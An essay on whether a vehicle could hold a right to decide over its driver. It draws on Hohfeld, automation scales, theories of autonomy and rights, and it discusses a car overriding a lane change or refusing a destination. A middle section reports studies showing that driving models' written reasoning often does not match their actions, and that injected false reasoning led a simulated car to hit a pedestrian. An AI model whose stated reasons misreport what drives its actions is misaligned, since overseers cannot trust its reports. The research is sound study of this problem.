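# Whether a machine could have a right to decide, and what that would do to the loop between people and vehicles

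## What a right to decide means in a vehicle

Cars and aircraft now do many things that people once had to do. Cars brake for obstacles and hold their lane, and some do all of the driving. The machine usually does roughly what the person at the wheel would have done, so who has the last word matters only when they conflict. A decision right is a recognised entitlement to settle a particular question, so that others must accept the outcome or follow a set procedure to change it. A court, for example, has a decision right over a verdict, which the losing party can appeal but not ignore. Answering whether a vehicle could have such a right, and how that would affect the people in and around it, requires philosophy, law and engineering.

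A driver on a motorway signals and starts to move into the next lane. The car's rear sensors detect a faster vehicle approaching in that lane, and the car's software predicts a collision if she continues. The software can steer back or brake to keep the car where it is, but the driver is still turning the wheel. She may not have seen the other vehicle, or she may have seen it, decided there is room, and started moving over to avoid something in the road ahead that the sensors have missed. The car cannot both change lane and stay put, so either the driver or the software has to prevail, and there may be only a second or two to settle which.

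"The car decides" could mean at least four things here. The weakest is that the car computes an option. Its software compares the closing speed with the gap and ranks staying in the lane above moving over. If the car then only turns on a light in the door mirror, the driver still chooses whether to move.

Or the car may have control, which means actually steering, braking or otherwise determining what the vehicle does at a given moment. If the steering motor pushes the wheel back and keeps the car in its lane, the car has control for as long as the motor is stronger than the driver's arms. Control in this sense is a matter of force, and a short circuit could produce the same movement.

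Authority is what the rules of a system permit a person or machine to do or decide, as distinct from what it is able to do. A manufacturer could fit a motor strong enough to overpower any driver but program it to use only a tenth of that force. The car would then be strong enough to overrule the driver but would not have the authority to do so. A right to decide goes further than authority. If the car had one, a driver who overpowered it by wrenching the wheel over would be making a decision that was not hers to make.

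People confuse control with authority often enough that the engineers who define the industry's terms try to avoid the word "control". SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from an association of vehicle engineers, warns that saying a driver "does not have control" may wrongly suggest "the loss of all human authority".

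### Hohfeld's four relations

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) distinguished four relations that the word "right" can refer to, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* defines each one.

A has a *liberty* (Hohfeld's own term was "privilege") to do something if and only if A has no duty not to do it. In the lane change, this means that the car may brake, but the driver has no duty to let it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* points out that a bare liberty is compatible with other people's liberty to interfere, which is why some legal philosophers doubt that it should be called a right. A car has only a bare liberty if it may push back against the driver and the driver may push harder.

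A has a *claim* that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. Here the driver's duty is to let the car brake. For the car to have a claim, she must owe that duty to the car. She might well owe it instead to the people in the faster vehicle, since they are the ones she would hit. The claim would then be theirs, and the car would only protect it.

A *power* is the ability to change one's own or someone else's liberties, claims and so on. A ship's captain who orders a midshipman to scrub the deck creates a duty, and an admiral who relieves the captain changes who may give orders. A car would have something like the admiral's power if it could change who is driving, because the driver's duties to steer and watch the road would then be replaced by different ones. The steering motor can change where the car goes by turning the wheels, but this changes nobody's duties unless a rule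 gives it that effect.

B has an *immunity* against A when A cannot change B's liberties, claims or powers. For the car, this would mean that its authority cannot be withdrawn mid-manoeuvre. An immunity holds against a particular party and can be very brief. For example, the driver might be unable to switch the function off for three seconds on the motorway, even though she was free to do so before setting out and the manufacturer is free to remove it next week.

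A right to decide requires more than permission to act, so a car that is merely permitted to brake does not have one. If others must accept the outcome of a decision, they have a duty, and somebody holds a corresponding claim. If they can change the outcome only by a set procedure, somebody also holds an immunity against their changing it any other way.

Lawyers usually think of a liberty as covering both doing a thing and not doing it. A child who must attend school is at liberty only to attend, which the philosopher Joel Feinberg called a "half-liberty". The encyclopedia's entry on legal rights makes a similar point about powers: if a judge has a duty to rule one way on some issue, it would be odd to say she has a right to rule that way, even though her ruling binds the parties. This problem bears on cars more than on most candidates for a right. A car whose software must brake whenever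 the predicted gap falls below a fixed threshold looks a lot like that judge. Its output may bind the driver, but whoever set the threshold made the decision. How far this undermines talk of a machine's decision depends on how much latitude the software has. A program that weighs the vehicle behind against a possible obstacle ahead has some, unlike one that applies a fixed threshold.

### In, on and out of the loop

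Engineers and regulators usually start with the human-machine loop, the cycle in which person and machine sense, decide, act and respond to each other while the vehicle moves. Three phrases, familiar from the debate over autonomous weapons, describe the person's role in it. With a human *in* the loop, the machine does nothing until a person starts the action. With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts by itself, but a person can abort the action. With a human *out of* the loop, no human action is involved. In the lane change, the car might propose to hold its lane and wait for the driver to agree, which is hardly practical at motorway speed. It might instead hold the lane unless she cancels, or hold it whatever she does.

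A person can be in the loop without having much say in the decision. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote a United States delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which observed that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve each strike exercises little if any judgment. A driver with one second to accept or refuse what the car proposes may exercise no more.

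Firlej and Taeihagh also separate two kinds of human control. Direct control concerns how far the machine depends on a person, for example whether an operator can override it. Indirect control concerns how far people can trust the system's performance. A car that can block its driver takes some direct control from her, but people may still have indirect control if engineers have tested the blocking function thoroughly. Firlej and Taeihagh add that a machine's independence can differ between observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The car in the example may watch the road behind entirely by itself and still leave the choice to the driver.

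### Scales of automation

The most influential of the finer scales dates from 1978, when the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels from human control to computer control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) reproduces them in a later summary. At Level 1 the computer offers no help. It offers a full set of options at Level 2, a shortlist at Level 3 and a single suggestion at Level 4, and at Level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. These are all changes of task, because the computer does more of the work but still acts only with a person's approval.

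Authority first moves to the computer at Level 6, where the computer goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a limited time, so silence now counts as consent. At Level 7 the human has no veto, but the computer must inform the human after it acts. At Level 8 it informs the human only if asked, and at Level 9 only if it decides to. Levels 8 and 9 reduce the human's knowledge but leave the authority to act unchanged. In Hohfeld's terms, the person at Level 7 has something like a claim to be told, at Level 8 only a power to demand it, and at Level 9 neither. At Level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the human.

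The lane change shows a gap in the scale. It covers permission before an act and reports after it, but a driver with her hands on the wheel objects *during* the act, and Levels 7 to 9 don't specify whether her objection counts. Perhaps the scale was never meant to be relied on so heavily. Shneiderman notes Sheridan's remark in 2000 that the level descriptions "have been taken more seriously than were expected". That same year, Sheridan and two colleagues split automation into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it). This at least makes it possible to describe a car that does nearly all of the first two and none of the third.

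The usual scale for cars comes from SAE International. Its current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), keeps the six levels of earlier editions and describes them in plainer words. From Level 3 up, the machine is an automated driving system (ADS), meaning hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while active, at least under stated conditions. The last column of the table follows the 2021 edition, which spelled out what the system does when a person asks to drive.

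| Level | What the system does | What the person does | If the person asks to drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained; it may warn or step in for a moment | Drives | Already driving |
| 1 | Steering or speed | Does the rest and supervises | System lets go at once |
| 2 | Steering and speed | Watches the road and supervises | System lets go at once |
| 3 | All the driving, under defined conditions | Stands ready to drive after an alert or an evident malfunction | System lets go at once |
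| 4 | All the driving under defined conditions, and its own fallback | Need not respond | System may delay |
| 5 | The same, in all conditions in which humans can drive | Need not respond | System may delay |

From Level 0 to Level 3, the system takes over more of the driving until it does all of it, but the person can still take it back on demand. SAE International gives a practical reason for this at Level 3, which is that the person must be able to take over whenever necessary, including after a failure the system may not be monitoring, such as a broken suspension part. Only the step from Level 3 to Level 4 changes who has final authority over the handover. A Level 4 system may delay returning control to make the transition smooth or to prevent a hazard, for instance in a tight curve. In Hohfeld's terms, this is close to a brief immunity. The step from Level 4 to Level 5 widens the conditions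 in which the system can drive but does not change who has authority. Even at Level 5, the standard's definition of the driving task excludes choosing the destination and time of travel.

One smaller exception is that systems at Levels 3 and 4 will not start outside the conditions their makers designed them for, which gives them modest authority over the person who wants to use them.

None of this amounts to a legal right. SAE International describes the roles as technical, not legal, and imposes no requirements. It treats a level as a statement of the manufacturer's design intent, which no set of tests could conclusively verify. The levels don't rank systems by merit or sophistication. Under these definitions, someone who falls asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car is still the person who is supposed to take over.

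The lane change poses a bigger difficulty because the standard's levels don't capture this plainest case of a machine overruling a person. If a Level 3 system is driving and the person asks to take over to change lane, then under the standard the system should hand over control, whatever is coming up behind (a separate collision-avoidance function might still step in). A Level 4 system may wait. But in the original example the driver is already driving, and the car interferes for a second or two. Both the 2021 and 2026 editions exclude automatic emergency braking and lane keeping assistance from the levels, on the ground that a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role. So a car that blocks its driver's lane change can be a Level 0 car.

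### Shneiderman's two dimensions

Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects to placing designs on a single line from human control to computer automation, because it implies that every gain in automation reduces human control. He uses two axes instead, so that a design can be high or low on each. Airbags and pacemakers combine high automation with low human control, because they must act before a person could. Riding a bicycle and playing the piano are the reverse, and a mousetrap is low on both. He wants designers to aim for high automation and high human control, especially in complex and poorly understood tasks. Surgical robots, for example, add to a surgeon's control by making more precise cuts possible.

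He warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control. His example of excessive automation is MCAS, an automatic flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX. It relied on a single sensor, the manual did not describe it, and pilots had no training in how to switch to manual override. But he approves of some machines that refuse to let people act, such as ignition locks that keep drunk drivers from starting their cars and train systems that stop engineers from speeding through curves.

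His complaint that SAE's levels build in the same trade-off seems only partly right. A Level 3 system does all the driving but must hand over control when the human asks, so automation is high and the human keeps the final say. The complaint applies more to how people read the levels than to the roles the standard assigns.

The two axes also help less with the lane change than with most of the journey. A car that displays the faster vehicle clearly and early enough gives the driver both more automation and more control, and may prevent the conflict. Once she is steering out and the car is steering back, no design can carry out both actions. Shneiderman accepts computer control when a person has no time to intervene, but the lane change is an awkward case because the driver has some time, though possibly not enough.

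Anyone asked to let the car make the final decision in that second would therefore have to settle several questions in order. Because a right needs a holder, the first questions are whether a machine can be autonomous in any sense beyond working without an operator, and whether it could hold a right itself or only exercise one that belongs to somebody else. The next is when the car's judgement should override the driver's, which depends on how likely each is to be wrong and how much harm each mistake would do. The answer is of little use until engineers can build a loop in which authority passes between driver and car without confusion, and their success can be checked against the record of vehicles that could overrule people and vehicles that could not. The last questions are who answers for the harm when the car overrules the driver and is wrong, and how much of this traffic law already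 allows.

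## Can a machine be autonomous?

The word "autonomous" originally described cities. *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* (Chesterman, 2019) traces it to the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law), which together described communities that made their own laws. Immanuel Kant applied the idea to individual people in the eighteenth century, and engineers now use the word for machines that run without an operator. These uses are easy to confuse. If a car drives across a city without help, that is good evidence that it is autonomous in the engineers' sense, but almost no evidence that it governs itself in Kant's sense.

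### Five accounts and their tests

Engineers usually mean operational autonomy, the capacity to carry out a task without an operator's input. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes it as the capacity to act "without external direction or control" and treats it as a matter of degree. Engineers can test for it by removing the operator and seeing how much of the task still gets done. *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (2007) points out that even a thermostat is an autonomous agent under one common definition, and proposes asking what a system is autonomous *about*. For example, a car could be autonomous about its speed but not its destination.

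*Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) defines the system as needing little or no human intervention "after deployment", but people may have settled everything that matters before then. Chesterman similarly says that an "autonomous" AI system decides without further human input, which is different from deciding "by itself".

For Kant, moral autonomy is the capacity to govern oneself by reasons or principles one accepts as one's own. He holds that rational beings have it because they can give themselves the moral law, and that a principle can be such a law only if they could will that everyone follow it. A system would be autonomous in this sense if it made the rules it acts on and accepted them because it saw that they were rational. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) calls this a very advanced form of autonomy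 because it presupposes agents who can govern themselves by rules they make.

In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a less demanding idea, that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. If she lights up anyway, she acts on a desire she does not endorse. Later philosophers built an account of autonomy from this idea, and on that account she is not governing herself at that moment. The test is therefore whether a system has any attitude towards its own motives, and whether that attitude helps determine which motive it acts on. Even people may not fully pass this test, because agents may find it difficult to identify with a particular motive, an objection that *Safeguarding Autonomy* (2025) credits to the philosopher David Velleman.

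In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker (2018) tests for autonomy by asking whether one can reasonably attribute reasons to a system and explain its behaviour by them. Any behaviour has a mechanical explanation, in terms of nerves or circuits. Some behaviour can also be explained as the outcome of deliberation, and Hooker counts only this behaviour as action. A mosquito's bite has only a mechanical explanation, because nobody can reasonably suppose that the mosquito thought it over. The same is true of a man's hiccups, but if he holds his breath to stop them, he probably has a reason, such as having often heard that it works.

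Hooker allows that an agent's behaviour may be predictable. He imagines a housework robot whose owner understands its program well enough to deduce everything it does. One day the robot leaves the dishes unwashed. When the owner asks why, it answers that a mechanic found rust in its joints and advised it to stay away from water. Hooker thinks it is rational to regard the robot as an agent if the owner can routinely have exchanges like this with it.

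The last account comes from biology. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* associates it with Francisco Varela's idea of autopoiesis, or self-production. A living cell makes the membrane and enzymes that keep it going, and if it stops making them, it ceases to exist. Things can therefore go well or badly *for the cell*, and its goals need not come from a designer. Some robotics researchers conclude that a machine would have goals of its own only if its activity similarly kept it in existence.

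### A planner with a fixed cost function

A conventional motion planner generates a set of possible paths for the next few seconds, scores each one with a formula and follows the path with the lowest score. Suppose a car is driving itself behind a slow lorry while a faster vehicle approaches in the next lane. With invented numbers, its cost function might be

$$J = 1000p + 2b + t$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of a collision, $b$ is the hardest braking needed (in metres per second squared) and $t$ is the time lost in seconds. Staying behind the lorry, with $p = 0.001$, $b = 1$ and $t = 20$, costs 23. Moving over, with $p = 0.03$ and no braking or delay, costs 30, so the car stays where it is. If an engineer had set the first weight to 500 instead of 1000, staying would cost 22.5 and moving over would cost 15, and the same car in the same traffic would have moved over.

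The planner easily passes the operational test because it chooses without help. It fails Kant's test because the engineer made the rule and the planner cannot consider whether to accept it. It also fails Frankfurt's test. The three terms could loosely be called its desires, but it has no view about whether safety *should* outweigh delay by that much. An engineer could add a second program that raises the collision weight in heavy rain, but that rule would also come from outside the planner.

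Whether the planner responds to reasons is harder to judge. The approaching vehicle is a good reason to stay, and the planner would move over if the vehicle were not there, so in that limited sense it responds to the reason. But it responds only to what its formula includes, and the formula has no term for leaving the gap open for an ambulance that needs it. Hooker also asks that the machine itself give reasons, whereas the planner produces only scores, which the engineer turns into an explanation.

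A self-driving car clearly fails the biological test. An engineer can add a term for a low battery to its planner, and the car will then go and charge itself. But the planner neither builds nor repairs anything it runs on, so nothing is good or bad for it.

### Driving models that write out their reasons

Some newer systems do produce reasons for their decisions. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and produces both text and a path for the vehicle. NVIDIA's model, introduced in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), uses images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and sometimes a navigation instruction. It then generates a "chain of causation", a short sentence that links a driving decision to its causes, such as nudging right because a stopped truck blocks the left of the lane. A separate component, the action expert, refines random noise in steps into 64 pairs of acceleration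 and curvature values, enough for about six seconds of driving.

Human annotators or OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the sentences in its training data. They looked for possible causes in the two seconds before a decision, then checked what the vehicle did in the following six. They chose the decision from a fixed list of fifteen, which includes changing lane and aborting a lane change, and wrote a sentence linking it to its cause. The model therefore learned to give the reasons an onlooker would give for someone else's driving. Because those reasons might not match what the model itself does, NVIDIA added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards agreement between the sentence and the path. It reports that this stage improved agreement by 37%, and that the model planned up to 12% more accurately on hard cases than a version without reasoning.

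The gain in accuracy does not show that the sentence guides the car. Learning to write reasons might improve a model's driving even if what it writes on a given occasion has no effect on the path. The design allows for this because the action expert, as *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes it, draws on the language model's stored record of everything it has processed, including the camera images as well as the sentence. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns of after-the-fact rationalisation in some designs, where the reasoning sounds coherent but has no causal link to the driving decision.

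The direct test is to change the sentence and keep everything else the same. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, did this in a driving simulator. On an empty road, they replaced the reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5, a later version, with text about a car ahead. In 5.9 seconds, the vehicle covered about 20 metres less than it otherwise would have. They also put a pedestrian near the kerb and supplied reasoning that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it always stopped with its own text. When a stopped car filled the lane instead, the false text made no difference.

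They also found that one piece of text from another model, ORION, reliably made it plan a shorter path. The same words shuffled into nonsense had almost exactly the same effect, and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect. The text therefore influences ORION's driving, but apparently through something other than its meaning.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on recorded footage from real roads. It compared each change to the meaning of a model's stated reason with a harmless paraphrase, to avoid counting sensitivity to wording, and used the effect of blanking the cameras as a yardstick. Changing the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's stated reason moved its path 14% to 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. The use of real footage probably explains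 most of the difference from the simulator results. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the Alpamayo models never trained on simulated images, which may have weakened their vision in the simulator and given the text more influence than it would have on a real road. Both experiments suggest that Alpamayo 1.5's stated reason has some influence on its path, but that the cameras have much more.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models went the way their text indicated. Alpamayo 1.5 went to the stated side, left or right, in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. That figure may exaggerate the problem, because the check looks at which side the path ends on, so a small nudge to the left on a road that bends right would presumably count as a contradiction. A third model, AutoVLA, matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, but changing the meaning of its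 text affected its path less than deleting the text altogether. So agreement between words and movement is poor evidence that the words caused the movement, since both may follow from the same images.

The models also don't seem to understand causes in traffic very well. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on questions such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. Accuracy on these questions did not correlate significantly with accuracy in planning paths, though with so few models only a strong correlation would have shown up.

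Researchers are trying to tie a model's driving more closely to its stated reasoning. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) trains a planner with a reward for faithful reasoning as well as for accurate paths, and *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes monitoring the match between the two while the vehicle drives. But as Nguyen and colleagues point out, a model that really acts on its text will also act on the mistakes in it. The car that hit the pedestrian was responding to its stated reason, but not to the reason that mattered, the presence of a person by the kerb.

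NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes Alpamayo 2 Edge, the newest version, a smaller model meant to run inside the car. It generates reasoning only when needed and skips it in routine driving. On Hooker's account, skipping it doesn't count against the model. He says people also drive mostly by habit and still exercise agency because they chose to get behind the wheel, though nobody has suggested that Alpamayo made such a choice.

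A model like Alpamayo does somewhat better than the planner on the five tests. It passes the operational test and comes closer to passing the reasons test, since it can pick up considerations that no engineer listed and put them into words that have some influence on the path. It does no better on Kant's test or Frankfurt's, because NVIDIA chose the list of decisions and the rewards, and the model cannot endorse or reject them. It does no better on the biological test either. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that for an AI to explain its own reasoning would require "far more serious moral autonomy" than people then attributed to AI systems. Driving models now write explanations without that autonomy, so either explaining requires less autonomy than Müller supposed, or much of what they write is not yet an explanation.

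### "Autonomous" as a category mistake

Spiegel (2024) reports in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* that the philosophers Julian Nida-Rümelin and Markus Gabriel object to engineers' use of "autonomous" because it blurs the line between autonomy and automatic operation. Both "autonomy" and "automaton" begin with the Greek for "self", but "autonomy" adds *nomos*, law, while "automaton" adds a root meaning movement. An autonomous being prescribes the rules that govern its actions, whereas an automaton carries out movements that somebody else programmed. On this view, calling a car autonomous because it runs unaided is a category mistake.

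If Nida-Rümelin and Gabriel are right, a car could do everything by itself and still govern itself no more than a lift does. This matters when deciding whether a car could have a right to decide. Someone might argue that a car becomes more autonomous as it does more by itself, and that autonomous beings are entitled to make their own decisions, so an advanced enough car should have a say in the lane change. On their view, this argument fails because "autonomous" means operating by itself in the first premise and governing itself in the second.

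Spiegel argues that the line must be fluid, because learning algorithms work quite independently of their programmers and are more autonomous than mere automatons such as coffee machines. She is right that "externally programmed" describes a trained model poorly, since no engineer at NVIDIA wrote a rule for exactly how far to nudge around a truck. But that doesn't mean the car gave itself the rule. Learning blurs the boundary between programmed and unprogrammed behaviour, but the philosophers' objection is about the difference between following rules and making them.

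The complaint shows that working automatically is different from self-government. Ruling out the possibility that a machine could ever govern itself would require a further argument about what machines can do, and we can't derive that argument from Greek roots.

### Hooker's argument that an autonomous machine would be ethical

Hooker agrees that autonomy takes more than running without an operator, but he thinks a machine could be autonomous and that people should hope it is.

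1. An agent acts only if its behaviour has an explanation in terms of reasons. The reasons can be bad ones, but they must be coherent enough to explain what the agent did.
2. Whether a reason justifies an act does not depend on who the agent is. If it justifies the act for one agent, it justifies it for every agent to whom the reason applies.
3. In acting for a reason, an agent therefore adopts a policy for everyone who has that reason.
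4. Some policies defeat themselves. If everyone lied whenever deception was convenient, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would no longer deceive.
5. An agent that lies for convenience is thus both adopting a policy and rejecting it. Its reasons contradict themselves, so they cannot explain its behaviour, and the behaviour is not an action at all.
6. All genuine actions are therefore ethical, and a machine that is truly autonomous is an ethical machine.

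The same argument applies to queue-jumping as to lying. Suppose a self-driving car passes a line of vehicles waiting at a motorway exit and pushes in at the front to save time. This saves time only because the others wait. If every car with the same reason did the same, there would be no queue to jump. On Hooker's view, the car's reason is therefore incoherent, and a fully autonomous car would join the back of the queue.

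The fifth step seems the weakest. A human driver who jumps the queue does so because she knows that most people will wait. Her reasons fully explain her behaviour, and anyone who knew them could have predicted it, but she could not use them to justify herself to the people she passed. Hooker needs her reasons to fail as an explanation, but the generalisation test shows only that they fail as a justification. He could answer that anyone who acts for a reason believes it justifies the act, but that seems false of many drivers, who know they are behaving badly and do it anyway. If what they do still counts as action, a machine could also be autonomous and behave badly.

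A second difficulty is that the test depends on how one describes the reason. Hooker relies on this when he defends lying to protect a refugee. A general policy of lying for convenience defeats itself, but if everyone hiding a refugee lied to the authorities, the refugee's whereabouts would stay secret even if the authorities believed nobody. A queue-jumper can also choose a description that passes. "Push in when a passenger is in labour" generalises well enough, but so does "push in when carrying this particular passenger". Hooker can say that the second is not the real reason, and he would probably be right, but then somebody has to find out what the real reason is. The experiments on driving models show how hard that can be, even when the machine writes a reason down.

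The conclusion also does not rule out machines that behave badly. If only ethical behaviour counts as autonomous, such machines are not autonomous, but they can still be on the road. Hooker expects some attempts to build autonomous machines to produce "clever scoundrels", and he wants safeguards against them.

Hooker's theory may help more with the lane change, whether or not the car is an agent. Hooker says decisions have conditions built into them. A man who steps into the road to catch a bus has decided to cross *if no car is coming*, so a bystander who pulls him out of the path of a car has not violated his autonomy. Similarly, a driver who begins to change lane has presumably decided to move over if the lane is clear. If she hasn't seen the faster vehicle, a car that steers her back is carrying out her plan, but if she has seen it and is swerving around something in the road, the car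 is defeating her plan. The two overrides look the same from outside, and the car's sensor data may not be enough to distinguish them.

### Goals that came from outside

A common objection is that a machine cannot be autonomous because somebody else gave it its goals. Spiegel notes that, by the standard engineering definition, an AI agent turns sensor input into output and has only the goals people define for it, whereas philosophers usually expect an agent to have deliberated about its goals.

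Hooker replies that nature and society do the same to people. Nobody chooses their genes, their first language or the values their parents teach them. If an outside origin ruled out autonomy, no human would be autonomous either. This seems to defeat the objection as it stands.

The comparison with upbringing has a limit, however, because a person can question the goals she was raised with. A woman whose parents raised her to take over the family firm can decide at thirty that she doesn't want to, and leave. She will decide partly by standards her parents gave her, but she can apply those standards to the goal, and even to each other. The planner has no way to evaluate whether its collision weight is too low. Alpamayo's training changed the model a great deal, but always toward rewards that NVIDIA had chosen.

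Learning brings machines somewhat closer to people. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (2024) cites Thomas Müller and Hans Briegel, who argue that free agents must be learning agents and that an agent's learning history becomes part of its identity. On this view, two cars that start with the same software but learn from different roads would differ in a way attributable more to the cars than to the factory. But a machine can learn to pursue a reward more effectively without learning to question it.

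Hooker thinks engineers could fix a machine's reasons in advance without compromising its autonomy, provided the reasons were coherent. That seems doubtful. If one person had, for his own purposes, settled every reason another would ever act on, including any reasons for changing her mind, most people would call her his puppet. Upbringing is rarely so thorough, and good parents usually hope it won't be. So getting its goals from others doesn't disqualify a machine from autonomy, but on Kant's and Frankfurt's accounts, being unable to revise them does. Present driving systems can't revise their goals, but no one has shown that this is true of machines in general.

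### A car that could refuse the destination

The chip-design company Synopsys explains the difference between "automated" and "autonomous" using the example of a passenger who asks to go to work. A fully automated car takes her there, whereas a fully autonomous one, which few people would buy, might decide to go to the beach.

Hooker would say that the example misrepresents autonomy. In his view, ethics places only modest constraints on behaviour, and within them engineers could give a machine any personality they liked, including a strong wish to take people where they ask to go. Such a machine would refuse only unethical requests. He admits that people's preferences may change and that their machines may then work against them.

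A man might ask his car to take him to the home of a former partner who has a court order against him. Many people would want the car to refuse, but it would need to know about the order and whether the court had since allowed him to collect his children there on Fridays. A taxi driver can ask questions, and a passenger she wrongly turns away can usually find another taxi, but someone whose own car wrongly refuses may be stranded.

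A machine doesn't need moral autonomy to refuse. The ignition locks that Shneiderman approves of keep drunk drivers off the road without any reasoning, and a legislature that wanted cars to respect court orders could require a similar check. People would then make the decision, and they could answer for it and change it. A car that could reject a lawful destination for reasons of its own would be more like a chauffeur than a vehicle. Some passengers might want that, but most would probably want to be able to dismiss the chauffeur, and Hooker thinks people would owe an autonomous machine better treatment than that.

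The lane change requires much less of the car. It has to detect the faster vehicle, predict the collision reliably and act in time. These are matters of operational autonomy, and the car can do them all even if its makers set all of its goals.

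## Can a machine hold a right, or only use someone else's?

The car in the lane change can do its job with goals its makers set. Whether it could also have a right to decide is a separate question, but it may not need a right of its own. A woman with power of attorney can sell her father's house, and a babysitter can send somebody else's child to bed. Both make decisions that others have to accept, using authority that somebody lent them.

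### The will theory and the interest theory

Hohfeld's four relations describe what rights consist of, but some combinations of them are not rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Your city council has no power to award you a pension, so you have an immunity against its awarding you one, but it would be odd to call that immunity a right. The Level 4 car that may delay handing back the wheel could be in the same position, since it has something close to an immunity. Whether that amounts to a right depends on what rights do for their holders. Philosophers have argued about this for centuries, and most have defended one of two theories.

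According to will theorists, including Kant and Hart, a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty. Hart called the right-holder "a small scale sovereign". The owner of a computer, for example, can decide whether to let a colleague use it. Someone who has received a promise can insist on it or release the other person from it.

For a car to have a right of this kind, the driver would need a duty to let it hold the lane, and the car would need the power to release her from that duty. Engineers could easily approximate that power by making the car stop resisting the wheel once it predicts a safe gap, and the law could treat this as the moment her duty ends. But a sovereign releases people at her own discretion, and a car that gives way at a fixed gap has no discretion, so its manufacturer looks more like the sovereign. A trained model such as Alpamayo has more latitude, but it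 still has no view about whether to insist on the duty or waive it.

Interest theorists hold that rights exist to make their holders better off. In Joseph Raz's version, the best known, a being that is capable of having rights has one if some aspect of its well-being is a sufficient reason to put others under a duty. A car would therefore need well-being to have a right, but nothing is good or bad for the car itself. If a collision dents it, the owner bears the loss. A cat crossing the road has a stronger claim under this theory because it can suffer, and its interest in not being run over might well be enough to put the driver under a duty. Under the will theory, the cat has no rights because it cannot release anyone from a duty.

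Neither theory fits ordinary ideas about rights very well. Under the will theory, infants and comatose adults have no rights, and there can be no rights that nobody can waive, such as the right not to be a slave. The interest theory has trouble explaining why some strong interests don't produce rights. You may badly want the lottery to pay out on your spouse's winning ticket, but you have no right that it do so.

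Present cars don't qualify as right-holders under either theory, so the choice between the theories hardly matters for them. It would matter for a machine that could understand its claims and decide whether to press them but felt nothing. A will theorist might accept such a machine as a right-holder, while an interest theorist would question whether a right could benefit it.

Some philosophers emphasise the standing to make demands instead. Stephen Darwall argues that someone with a claim has the authority to resist, to complain and perhaps to obtain compensation. A car that pushes back on the wheel and sounds an alarm does resist, and in a loose sense it complains. But breaking a duty owed to someone also wrongs them, which normally calls for an apology. If the driver forces the wheel over and clips the faster vehicle, she owes the people in it an apology, but it would be strange for her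 to apologise to her own car as well.

### Rights that serve other people

The interest theory has a second difficulty, which is more useful here. Many people have rights that are not for their own benefit. A judge's power to send a convict to prison cannot be justified by what she gains from doing so. Raz himself noticed that a journalist's interest in protecting his sources is not enough to put others under a duty. He thought the public's interest in independent media provided most of the justification. The philosopher Frances Kamm replied that the journalist's right then doesn't fit Raz's definition, which requires the right-holder's own interest to be a sufficient reason for the duty.

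A car's authority would resemble the judge's more than the computer owner's, because the car would be allowed to hold its lane for the sake of its driver and the people in the faster vehicle. But a judge can also explain her sentence, withdraw from a case in which she has an interest, and lose her job for taking bribes. A traffic light might be a closer comparison. Drivers must stop when it turns red, whatever they think of its timing, yet nobody thinks the light has a right to stop them. Whoever runs the roads has that authority and exercises it through the light.

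A car could have authority over its driver in two ways. It could hold an original right, which others would have to respect for the car's own sake, or a delegated permission, which derives from someone else's right and serves someone else's purposes. A software update that removed the lane-holding function could wrong a car with an original right. If the car had only a delegated permission, the update might cheat the owner, who had paid for the function, but it could not wrong the car.

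A delegated permission is also more limited, because people cannot lend rights they don't have. A driver who is not allowed to exceed the speed limit cannot authorise her car to exceed it.

### "Responsibility before freedom"

In *Responsibility before freedom*, MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke (2025) argue that machines can act only on borrowed rights. They write about the responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no one seems to be to blame. Before asking who is responsible for what the machine did, they ask why anyone allowed it to act freely.

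Their argument starts from the premise that freedom of action is reciprocal. A citizen can pursue her plans without interference because other people have a duty to leave her alone, and she has the same duty towards them. They support this with the forfeiture theory of punishment. Imprisoning a man would normally violate his rights, but on this theory the state may imprison a burglar because he temporarily lost some of his rights by violating other people's.

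They conclude that nobody should have freedom of action unless they can recognise the same right in others and are open to blame or punishment for violating it. They then assume that present machines meet neither condition. It follows that machines should not have freedom of action in their own right.

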